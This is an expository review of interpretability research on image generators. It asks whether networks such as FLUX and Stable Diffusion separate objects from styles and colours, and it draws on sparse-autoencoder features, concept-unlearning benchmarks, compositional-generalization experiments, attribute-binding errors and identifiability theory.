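Adding a feature to the image often produced an effect that matched its description, but only if the prompt already suggested something similar. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. The anime feature behaves like the GAN's door units, which produced doors on walls but had no effect in the sky. It may well represent a style, but it doesn't produce that style in every scene.

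Most of this work was on layer 18, one of the early blocks of FLUX where exchanging the prompt changed neither the object nor the colour. Adding features there did change pictures, so the lack of effect from exchanging the prompt evidently didn't mean that the early blocks are inactive.

### Removing styles and objects from the same set of pictures

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) comes closest to a proper double dissociation test with sparse features. It uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for methods that remove concepts from image generators. The benchmark pairs each of 20 objects with each of 50 styles, using prompts of the form "an image of a butterfly in cartoon style", and includes classifiers that recognise both objects and styles. An experimenter can therefore remove an object and check whether the styles remain, and vice versa.

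The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles, each on activity from all 50 denoising steps, at two neighbouring blocks that had worked best for the purpose. To find the features for a concept $c$, they compared each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with and without it:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{not } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{not } c)}.$$

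Here $\mu_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$. A feature that supplies 4% of all activity in butterfly pictures and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.039. Few features scored much above zero, and the method selected about two per object on average. During generation, wherever a selected feature was more active than usual, the method multiplied it by a negative number. This reverses the feature, which is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero.

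The table includes SalUn, an older method that retrains the network's weights, for comparison.

| Method | Removed | Removed concept no longer recognised | Others of its kind still recognised | Other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | a style | 96.76% | 98.70% | objects: 98.10% |
| Sparse features | an object | 84.23% | 90.05% | styles: 76.78% |
| SalUn | a style | 86.26% | 90.39% | objects: 95.08% |
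| SalUn | an object | 86.91% | 96.35% | styles: 99.59% |

Removing a style left the objects almost untouched. Removing an object worked less well in every column, and the classifier then failed to recognise the style in almost a quarter of the pictures. Even so, the results show a double dissociation, because styles were affected far more than objects in the first row and far less in the second. This wouldn't happen if one of the two were simply more fragile.

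Removing objects doesn't inevitably damage styles. SalUn removed objects slightly more often and kept nearly every style, so a picture without its main object can still give the classifier enough to judge the style by. The damage may occur because the object features contain some style, or because the intervention is too strong. Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −1 for all styles but had to tune the strength separately for each object.

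The small number of features is enough to answer the question about the generator with forty door patterns. If the network had a separate feature for a butterfly in each of the 50 styles, removing two of them would remove butterflies in two styles, or 4% of the pictures. The actual figure for objects was 84%, so a typical object feature must be active across most of the styles. No experiment on GAN units provides comparable evidence, because none tested an object class in so many appearances.

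One attack on the method searched for five meaningless tokens that would bring the removed concept back when placed before the prompt. It defeated several methods that retrain the network, but hardly affected removal with sparse features, presumably because these features respond to the concept in the image however the prompt evokes it.

This result may not hold for ordinary image generators. The benchmark's creators had fine-tuned this copy of Stable Diffusion on the same objects and styles, and Cywiński and Deja trained the autoencoders on prompts that paired every object with every style. Both steps favour separate features, because 20 objects and 50 styles need 70 features if objects and styles are represented separately, but 1,000 if each pair has its own. Ordinary generators are trained on photographs in which barns have wooden doors and banks do not, so their training doesn't favour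 separate features in the same way.

"Style" is also mostly a property of the whole picture here. In the published heatmaps, the features for a style called Bricks are active on the background but not on the object, so they can hardly represent what the object itself looks like. In the object-removal tests, the classifier's failure to recognise a butterfly doesn't show that the butterfly is gone, because the classifier could also fail to recognise a badly distorted one.

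### When objects and styles form

Tinaz and colleagues studied the order in which objects and styles form in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps. To label a feature, they compared its map with the outlines of objects in the finished image and required an intersection over union above 0.5.

The researchers used these labels to predict where each noun in a new prompt would appear. At the first step, features from the middle of the network already predicted the outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26, though the network's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable. By the middle step, the predictions had almost stopped improving. The features became more specific towards the end. At the last step, the region labelled "church" no longer included the doors and windows, which had their own features.

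Researchers tried to make a bee, a book or a dog appear in one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them everywhere else. They also added features for cartoon, beach and painted looks at every position.

| Stage | Forcing an object into one quarter | Adding a style feature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| early | the object moves there | the composition changes, the style does not |
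| middle | the object stays, with some distortion | the style changes, the composition does not |
| late | small details change | fine texture changes |

So there is a period when objects can be moved but the style can't be set, and a later one when only the style can be set. The layout result agrees with Chen and colleagues, who could shift an object only during the first steps.

The early failure with style is harder to interpret. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step. For the other steps, they used the features whose labels were closest in meaning to those of the chosen features. The labels were lists of objects, so a feature matched to the cartoon feature might not produce cartoons. The first step may lack a cartoon feature, or it may have one that the matching missed.

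In one failed attempt to move an object, they added the book features to the upper left at the middle stage. The large book stayed where it was, but a teacup in that quarter turned into a book. At this stage the features could no longer move an object, but they could still change its class. It would be interesting to know whether the new book kept the teacup's colour.

Because each step had its own autoencoder, this method can't follow one feature through time. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, train a single autoencoder on the whole sequence of steps. The difficulty is that most activity at one step carries over to the next. They therefore fit a linear prediction and keep the activity at the first recorded step, then only what the prediction misses:

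$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose activity for a door first appears at the third recorded step with strength 5, and each later step keeps 90% of it. The raw values are 0, 0, 5, 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65. If the prediction is exact, subtracting it leaves 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, which shows the step at which the door appeared.

Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known points. They then used the five features that changed most to identify when the switch happened. They were right in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. An autoencoder trained on the raw sequences also got 25%.

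In principle, the method could show whether "door" enters before "wood". So far it can show when a change happens, but Yeung and colleagues report that the five features don't identify the type of edit. They also report that what the features mean and cause is still an open question.

### Features in the text encoder

Some studies train the autoencoder on the text encoder instead of the image network. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, and found features that made people elderly, added sunglasses or turned the picture into anime. The edits were not very specific. CLIP similarity between the picture and its original prompt fell from 0.264 to 0.216, and adding the new attribute to the prompt raised it only to 0.228.

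Even a perfect result of this kind would be weak evidence of how the image network builds a picture, because "elderly" and "woman" are already separate words in the prompt. The network might combine them into one pattern for elderly women and still produce the same edit.

The same limit applies to individuals. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, removed one celebrity at a time from the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked what happened to similar people, such as Joe Biden when the target was Barack Obama. From the sparse codes $z$ of prompts with and without the name, they computed a direction $d$ that points towards the target. At each token they then subtracted only as much of it as was there:

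$$\alpha = \max\big((z-\mu)\cdot d,\, 0\big), \qquad z' = z - \alpha d.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average code of prompts about other people. A token that lies 3 units towards Obama moves back by 3, and a token on the other side doesn't change.

A face-recognition network compared each picture with the one the unedited model made from the same prompt and noise. The average similarity was 0.160 for the eight targets and 0.760 for people similar to them. The unedited model's pictures of one person, made from three different prompts, had similarities to each other of about 0.15 to 0.66. The edit therefore changed similar people less than rewording the prompt would have. The figures exclude pictures without a detectable face, which were 20.8% of the targets' pictures and 3.4% of the others.

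The directions for most pairs of people overlapped little, but those for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlapped more, so removing one could still affect the other. Using sparse features helped preserve the faces of similar people. When Shivam and colleagues applied the same correction to the encoder's ordinary activity instead, it removed the targets about equally well, but those faces kept a similarity of 0.722, compared with 0.848 with sparse features.

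The direction for Elon Musk also responded to "CEO of Tesla", 63% as strongly as to his name, so it represents more than the name's spelling. But it is still part of how the text encoder represents people. This experiment would give the same result whether the image network drew Obama and Biden with entirely separate features or with the same features in different proportions.

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, come somewhat closer to the image network. They generate many pictures from one prompt, such as "a picture of an elf", and compute how the vector for "elf" would have to change to turn one picture into another. A sparse autoencoder then sorts these changes into directions. The directions reflect differences that the prompt left open, but they are specific to the word, so a direction that puts armour on elves might not put armour on horses.

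### How the dictionary affects the answer

A list of sparse features, often called a dictionary, depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as on the network. The sparsity rule can hide a separation that exists in the network. Suppose a layer represents "door" as (1, 0) and "wood" as (0, 1), so a wooden door gives (1, 1). If the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time ($k = 1$), a dictionary with these two directions can represent only the door or the wood, which leaves a squared error of 1. A dictionary with a single direction for wooden doors, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the activity almost perfectly. Training would favour the second dictionary, and researchers would report a feature for wooden doors in a network that represents door and wood separately.

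With $k = 2$, both dictionaries work equally well. Real autoencoders allow far more active features, but a real position also has far more properties to describe, so training still somewhat favors features that combine properties. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so "door" would probably split into wooden, glass and stone doors as the dictionary grows. A small one might merge doors with gates. Surkov and colleagues tried several sizes and found that larger dictionaries rebuilt the activity better, but this doesn't establish which size best matches the variables the network uses.

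This objection is a good reason not to infer tangled variables from combined features, but it does less to weaken the positive results. A dictionary with thousands of features has room for a separate feature for each of the 1,000 pairs of object and style in UnlearnCanvas, yet about two features per object were enough to remove most objects. *SAEmnesia* (2025) makes a milder criticism of that method, that training without labels may spread one concept over several features, and trains the autoencoder with supervision instead. That may give tidier features, but if labels help decide which feature represents "butterfly", a close match between feature and concept is weaker evidence of how the network was organised beforehand.

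The features found also depend on the type of dictionary. Shabalin and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a method that fills the dictionary with actual samples of the network's activity. The two scored about equally on the automatic test of interpretability. On inspection, however, the samples mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features stood for concrete things such as hats and faces. Someone who used only one of these methods on FLUX might therefore conclude that it represents mainly surfaces, or mainly objects.

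The features may also reflect the pictures rather than what the network learned in training. Two patches of blue sky produce similar activity even in a network with random weights, so an autoencoder could find a "sky" feature in that network too. Shabalin and colleagues warn that their automatic descriptions may pick up on simple characteristics such as colour. In the UnlearnCanvas experiment, even randomly chosen sparse features identified the object in a picture far better than guessing.

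Interventions partly answer this objection, because a network with random weights draws nothing that a feature could change. If changing a cartoon feature turns a picture into a cartoon, that shows the feature affects the image, which its description alone could not show. These experiments should still compare the feature with random directions of the same length. Sparse features also need the random-weights control that Chen and colleagues ran for their linear probes.

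Olson and colleagues ran a related experiment on DINOv2, a network that recognises images. Of the 491,520 sparse features their autoencoder found, 479 covered a category such as whales or warships almost completely, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. This shows that the autoencoder finds directions in a trained network that match categories more often than random ones do, but not how many it would find in an untrained network.

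### Measuring invariance directly

The scores used to select features don't distinguish a feature for doors from one for wooden doors. Here are invented average activities for two such features, in pictures where half of the doors and half of the tables are wooden.

| Feature | Wooden door | Stone door | Wooden table | Stone table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "door" | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "wooden door" | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

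Suppose two features both average 8 on doors and 0 on tables, but the first is equally active on doors in every style, while the second is inactive on doors in at least one style. Cywiński and Deja's formula gives both the same score if the other features are equally active throughout. Dividing a feature's lowest average on doors in any style by its highest would separate them, giving 1 for the first and 0 for the second. This ratio could be calculated for every object in the UnlearnCanvas pictures, across 50 styles. Cywiński and Deja instead show heatmaps in which the butterfly features are active on butterflies in several styles.

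The method partly ensures that features don't depend on position, because the autoencoder applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, so a feature is the same direction wherever it appears. Training could still produce separate features for doors on the left and doors on the right if the network's activity differs between them. The experimenters could move a bee, a book and a dog into any quarter of the picture, which suggests that the features for those objects aren't split by position. However, they switched on every feature labelled with the object's name, and some of these may have mattered only in certain places.

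The closest thing to a numerical test across appearances again uses DINOv2. Olson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's sparse features for ordinary photographs, then tested it on pencil sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. It scored 63.38% on sketches and 66.31% on artistic renditions, compared with 62.18% and 75.15% for a classifier that used the network's original activity. The sparse features thus kept the class recognisable when colour and texture disappeared, but lost some of that information when artists also changed the forms. These results cover thousands of features together, and DINOv2 recognises images but doesn't generate them.

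## Testing whether models recombine objects with new appearances

A generator with one variable for "door" and another for "glass" should be able to draw a glass door even if its training pictures contained none, while one that stores a separate pattern for each kind of door it has seen would have no pattern for a glass one. Researchers can therefore test for separate variables without looking inside the network, by leaving some combinations out of the training pictures and then requesting them.

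Success at drawing a new combination is evidence that a network doesn't store only whole combinations. It doesn't prove that each property has its own variable, because the network might also produce the new combination by blending similar ones it has learned. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network may represent doors and glass separately and still not draw a glass door. The text encoder may mix up the words, or later layers may suppress an unusual result, as they did with doors in the sky.

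Nobody can list every combination of object and appearance in a large text-to-image model's training data, so the clearest tests use small networks trained from scratch on simple drawings.

### Held-out shapes, colours and sizes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on drawings of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small. The training images covered only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. Each request was given as three numbers, one per property, instead of a sentence, so no text encoder could cause errors.

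The network learned the training combinations first, then the combinations one property away from them, such as small blue circles, and finally small blue triangles, which differ from every training combination in at least two. By the fourth pass through the training data, the objects had roughly the right shapes and sizes but were mostly red, as in three of the four training combinations. Blue appeared around the 20th pass for the combinations one property away and around the 40th for small blue triangles.

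Okawa and colleagues scored a picture by multiplying three probabilities, each the probability that one property was right. If a network gets each property right 50% of the time, the score is 0.5³, or 12.5%. At 90% each, it is 0.9³, or about 73%. The score therefore rises almost sixfold even though accuracy on each property less than doubles.

They also give a simple model of learning. Suppose that at every step a network has a chance $p$ of learning each of $n$ properties, independently, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all of them by step $t$ is

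$$P = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 3$, the network has a 52% chance of having learned any given property after 7 steps, but only a 14% chance of having learned all three. After 22 steps, the chances are 90% and 73%. A sudden jump in the score for a combination therefore doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. A low score doesn't show that the properties are entangled either, because one slowly learned property can keep the score low, as colour did in the experiment.

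The rule assumes that errors in different properties are independent. If each of the three properties is right in 90% of pictures, all three could be right in as few as 70%, if no picture has more than one error, or as many as 90%, if the errors all fall in the same pictures. Counting the fully correct pictures would test this assumption, because a share far from the rule's 73% would mean that the errors depend on one another.

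In another version of the experiment, the only small objects in the training pictures were blue triangles. When Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the network drew small triangles. The number for size could have meant either "small" or "small triangle" in the training pictures, and the network had learned something closer to "small triangle". Further training on large blue triangles didn't fix this, and adding small circles made the network forget other combinations.

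### How many combinations a network needs to see

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests of this kind with a diffusion transformer. They varied what share of the possible combinations appeared in the training pictures and tested the network on the rest. The table gives the percentage of held-out combinations in which the shape was right.

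| Properties combined | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape and colour | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| shape and size | 34.4 | 82.5 | 93.7 |
| shape and position | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| shape and number of objects | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The failure in the last row is weak evidence about internal variables. At 75%, most of the pictures showed touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one object.

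With the total number of images fixed, more combinations raised accuracy, while more images of each combination brought no consistent gain. In another test, on shape and colour, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% whenever it appeared in six or more. A network that has seen triangles in two colours can fit them by learning one pattern for each colour, but each further colour makes a separate variable for "triangle" more useful. Photographs of doors may well offer enough variety for common materials but not for rare ones.

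Sethi and colleagues also trained one network on size, position, shape and colour together, then requested positions outside the training range. The network never put the shape in the requested position. It got the colour right in every picture but the shape right in only 32.0%, even though the requested shapes were familiar. So in this network, shape depended on position but colour did not. When asked for an unfamiliar size, the network still got shape, position and colour right.

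These drawings require a model to separate colour from outline, which is easier than separating a class from its appearance. All the triangles have the same form, whereas doors vary in shape as well as material. Faces are a more realistic test. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) held out combinations of gender, hair colour and smile from training. It linked success on those combinations to a training objective that uses continuous values rather than discrete codes, and to complete labels for every property. Networks trained on the same pictures can therefore differ in whether they recombine properties.

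### Capabilities that ordinary requests don't reveal

A network may also be able to draw a combination before it does so on request. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue ones. In some of the five training runs, the model drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and in the others it never learned to.

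Park and colleagues then tried two other ways of getting the combination from the same networks. One was to request a much stronger blue than any in the training pictures. The other was to change the vector $h$ into which the network converts the request:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}.$$

This adds some of the direction for "blue" and removes some of the direction for "large". Both methods produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps onward in every run, including runs in which the ordinary request never produced them.

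The comparison somewhat favours the interventions, because Park and colleagues tried several strengths and, for the stronger blue, report the best of five. But the same methods failed at earlier stages of training, so trying several strengths is not enough to make a network generate small blue circles if it lacks the ability.

To see what was missing at 6,000 steps, they took the fully trained version of the part that converts requests into vectors and put it into earlier versions of the network. When the fully trained network responded to ordinary requests, these hybrids did too, as long as the earlier version came from about the time the interventions started to work or later. By then, the rest of the network could evidently combine "small" with "blue", and only the conversion of the request took longer to learn.

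The training photographs of faces included no women with hats. After two million training steps, the network still drew women without hats when asked for women with hats, but changing its internal vector did produce them.

If a model fails to draw what a prompt asks for, that is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks separate variables, and a benchmark based on prompts can underestimate what the network represents. The interventions show that the network can be made to combine two properties, but they don't show that it does so when drawing an ordinary picture.

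### Shape against texture

Researchers can also learn about a generator by making it recognise pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. They added noise to a test picture $x$ and had the model remove it, once for each possible class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The class whose prompt gave the closest reconstruction was the answer:

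$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\,w_t\, \lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise at level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for class $y$, and the weight $w_t$ gives low noise levels more influence. The study also tested Parti, a generator that builds a picture piece by piece and can directly compute how probable a picture is for each prompt.

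Some test pictures had the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Accuracy in the table is for a wider set of 17 collections of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures.

| Model or observers | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
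| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 |
| People | 96% | – |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 0.80 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 0.55 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, a standard classifier | 21% | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 0.43 |

All three generators had a shape bias of 92% to 99%, within the range of individual people. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used in diffusion training explains much of this, because it hides fine texture before it hides outlines. Adding such noise to ResNet-50's training pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, although its accuracy fell. But Parti doesn't use diffusion, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

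The test shows whether shape or texture decides a model's answer when the two conflict, not whether the model stores them separately. A generator with forty door patterns could score 100% by choosing the best match by outline alone, while a network with perfectly separate variables for shape and texture would score 0% if its answers relied on texture. CLIP's shape bias fell from 80% to 57% when the researchers used more prompts, although its weights, and so whatever they store, were the same.

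The usual contrast between image generators and classifiers, which are said to rely on texture, is also disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour cues one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They found that convolutional networks such as ResNet rely mainly on local shape. A test that forces a network to choose between a dog's outline and a clock's surface may not measure how much the network uses shape or texture in normal pictures.

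### Colours on the wrong object

When a prompt names several objects, a generator must also attach each property to the right object. A model asked for a red cube and a blue ball may draw a blue cube or give both objects a purple tint. Researchers call this an attribute binding error.

A swapped colour is, if anything, a sign that colour and object are separate variables, because the red could not move to the ball if "red cube" were a single pattern. But separate variables don't by themselves record which colour belongs to which object. If a network described the whole picture with four numbers, for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball", a red cube with a blue ball would have exactly the same description as a blue cube with a red ball. Feature maps can record which colour goes with which object by representing "red" and "cube" at the same positions.

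In the opposite error, an object keeps its usual colour despite the prompt, as when a model asked for a white stop sign draws a red one. This error does suggest that object and appearance are entangled somewhere in the system. A benchmark that counts both errors as "wrong colour" can't show which problem a model has.

Some mix-ups start in the text encoder. In an early experiment with Stable Diffusion, *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) took the vectors for "a red apple" from the longer prompt "a green bag and a red apple" and generated a picture from them alone. The apple had large green regions, so the vector for "red" also contained information from the earlier word "green". Other errors came from attention. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the model attended to the word "bird" when drawing the bear's mouth and gave the bear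 a beak.

The image network can also keep properties apart better than other models that read the same text vectors. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier, with OpenCLIP, which has the same text encoder. The diffusion model made fewer binding errors in every category tested, though it was more easily misled by backgrounds and by the order of objects' sizes. Spingarn and colleagues likewise found that current image networks do much of the matching themselves. But *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) reports that a model that recognises the right pairing may still fail to draw it.

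Networks might keep properties in place through locality, where each part of the picture depends only on nearby pixels and on the relevant part of the request. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, studied whether networks could draw more objects than they had seen together in training. The networks that succeeded were the ones with this locality, and enforcing it in a failing network made that network succeed. The experiment was about the number of objects, not their colours, but it shows that a network can fail on new scenes because of how it connects requests to positions.

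### Binding errors in recent models

*Color Bind* (2025) found that pretrained models got colours right much more often for single objects than for several objects in different colours, because the colours switched or leaked between objects. It also tested five methods designed to fix this during generation, and all five made the colours of single objects worse.

*SANEval*, a benchmark from February 2026, groups models' scores by the number of objects in the prompt. These are its colour scores, where 1 is perfect.

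| Model | 1 object | 2 objects | 3–5 objects | 6–10 objects | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Colour scores fall in crowded scenes, as we would expect if colours move between objects. But no model scores above 0.67 even with one object, when the colour has no other object to move to, so much of the shortfall must have another cause. Shape scores are lower still, and GPT Image 1's fall from 0.41 with one object to 0.10 with more than ten.

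Other benchmarks give a very different impression. *UniGenBench++* (2025) gives Nano Banana 98.33 out of 100 for colour, and its successor, Nano Banana Pro, 99.17 for colour, 97.64 for material and 85.00 for shape. *RAISE* (March 2026) reports 98% for colours on GenEval, an older test, with a method that generates about 19 pictures per prompt and refines them. According to *EPIC* (May 2026), GenEval is now "substantially saturated", and its automatic judge has become less reliable on newer pictures.

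Binding errors have become rarer in the best models, but some models still make them. In a June 2026 comparison in *WeGenBench*, GPT-Image-2 and Hunyuan gave every object in a crowded scene its own colour and material, while colours and materials bled between objects in pictures by GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. None of these benchmarks controls the models' training data, so a model that correctly draws a blue apple may be combining a familiar object with a new colour or reproducing something from its training data.

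### Tracing a wrong colour to its source

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for the internal cause of object colours that are hard to change. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input using a few features. Transcoders make it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature raises or lowers a later one.

In FLUX.1, one image feature is active on red regions of any object. For the prompt "a white stop sign", features on the word "white" lowered this feature's activation, but features on the words "stop sign" raised it by more, and the sign came out red. The network therefore had a colour variable shared across objects, and here the object's name set it.

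Mazur and colleagues tested this explanation on eight prompts with unusual colours, using 30 pictures per prompt. They reversed and greatly amplified the red feature, either alone or with three other features chosen in different ways. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2% | 0.8% |
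| red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| with three features most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| with three features often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| with three features traced as causes of red | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The traced features did not give the requested colour significantly more often than the features that are often active together with red, but they destroyed fewer objects. With the traced features, 33 of the 240 pictures (13.8%) lost their object. These included all 30 pictures for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", so the other seven prompts lost only three objects in total. The network could evidently draw most of these objects without their usual red, but not strawberries.

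Park and colleagues had produced a similar attachment on purpose. They trained a network on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and deleted the word "red" from some of the requests for triangles. As they deleted more, the network responded to requests for blue triangles with purple ones and then red ones, because it had to learn the colour from "triangle" alone. Captions of strawberries seldom mention that they are red, so FLUX.1 may have learned to make strawberries red in the same way.

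Even then, the network could separate the two properties to some extent. With half of the colour words deleted, ordinary requests for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while requests for a stronger blue succeeded in all five after about 1,000 steps. The strawberry might likewise remain in the image under a weaker intervention, since Mazur and colleagues multiplied the features by −80 for every prompt. Gradually reducing that strength would show whether the strawberry turns blue before it disappears.

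## What theory says about separating object from appearance

Training a GAN or a diffusion model does not require it to have a separate variable for "door". Yet in the experiments on FLUX and UnlearnCanvas, networks kept objects largely separate from colours or styles. Theorists study when to expect such a separation. They call the factors behind a set of pictures identifiable if every model that produces the same pictures with the same frequencies must contain the same factors, apart from differences in order and scale.

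### Two codes for the same pictures

Without further assumptions, pictures don't identify their factors, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose a generator draws doors from two independent random numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. The first, $z_1$, sets the door's width, and the second, $z_2$, sets how red it is. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

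$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new number has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because $u_1$ and $u_2$ are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so the pair has the same distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$.

A second generator can therefore take $u_1$ and $u_2$ as its input and draw a door with width $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and redness $(u_2-u_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Raising $u_2$ by 1 then raises both the width and the redness by about 0.71. But any given door is equally common in both generators' output, so no collection of pictures, however large, is enough to tell which generator made it.

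The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors, as long as each varies continuously. Infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. If the factors aren't normally distributed, rotating them would change their distribution, so the proof first stretches each factor into a normal one, then rotates them and undoes the stretching.

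Object classes can have the same problem, even though they don't vary continuously. Suppose half of all pictures show doors and half show windows, and half of each are wooden and half are stone. One can describe these pictures by object and material, or by material and a third variable, "pair", which has one value for wooden doors and stone windows and another for stone doors and wooden windows.

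| Picture | Object | Material | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| wooden door | door | wood | A |
| stone door | door | stone | B |
| wooden window | window | wood | B |
| stone window | window | stone | A |

A set of pictures might show a door or a window, made of wood or stone, with all four combinations equally common. We can pair the wooden door with the stone window, and the stone door with the wooden window. Material and pair are then independent of each other and together determine the picture, just like object and material. But changing the material while keeping the pair also changes the object, so a wooden door becomes a stone window.

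Uneven frequencies can resolve the ambiguity. If 60% of the pictures show doors and, independently, 70% show wood, pair A makes up 60% of the wooden pictures but only 40% of the stone ones, so object and material are the only two independent variables of this kind. This helps only if objects and materials are independent, and in photographs they usually aren't.

The theorem is about the code that enters a generator. The second door generator might start by computing width and redness from $u_1$ and $u_2$, and its inner layers would then have a variable for each. However, the same argument applies to any inner layer, because later layers can undo any mixing there. If the mixing is a plain rotation, width is still a direction in the layer's activity, so a search for directions could find it. But if the angle of rotation grows with distance from the centre, two normally distributed numbers keep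 the same joint distribution, and no single direction represents width. A generator can therefore match the pictures without having separate units, or even separate directions, for width and redness.

### Thousands of networks and their random seeds

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders to find out how often training produces separate variables in practice. They used seven sets of simple pictures, such as drawn shapes and views of cars. They compared six training objectives meant to encourage separation, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They scored the networks with six measures of disentanglement, including the disentanglement part of DCI.

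On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A good run at a poorly chosen strength often scored higher than a bad run at a well-chosen one.

The researchers didn't find a way to recognise the good runs without labels either. Quantities such as the reconstruction error didn't reliably indicate which networks had separate variables. The researchers also took the settings that had scored best in one run and used them with a new seed. On the same pictures and measure, these settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with different pictures, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

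The percentages don't carry over to GANs or diffusion models, which are much larger and learn from photographs. But the effect of the seed is a reason for caution about any study of a single trained generator. Training the same church generator ten times and checking each for door units would show whether they appear regularly. The choice of measure can also matter. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled, and the ranking of StyleGAN's codes relied on one of them.

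### Biases of real networks

Locatello and colleagues don't conclude that separation is impossible in practice, because the theorem covers arbitrary generators. A network's design makes some solutions easier to learn than others, and real pictures have structure that a suitable design can exploit. Separation requires both, because the design must favour particular factors and those must be the factors behind the pictures.

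One such bias comes from functions that set negative values to zero. They act on each unit separately, so rotating a layer's activity before applying them can change the result, even if the network then reverses the rotation. For example, the function turns activity of (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activity by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This makes single units more than an arbitrary choice of axes, but it doesn't determine what they represent.

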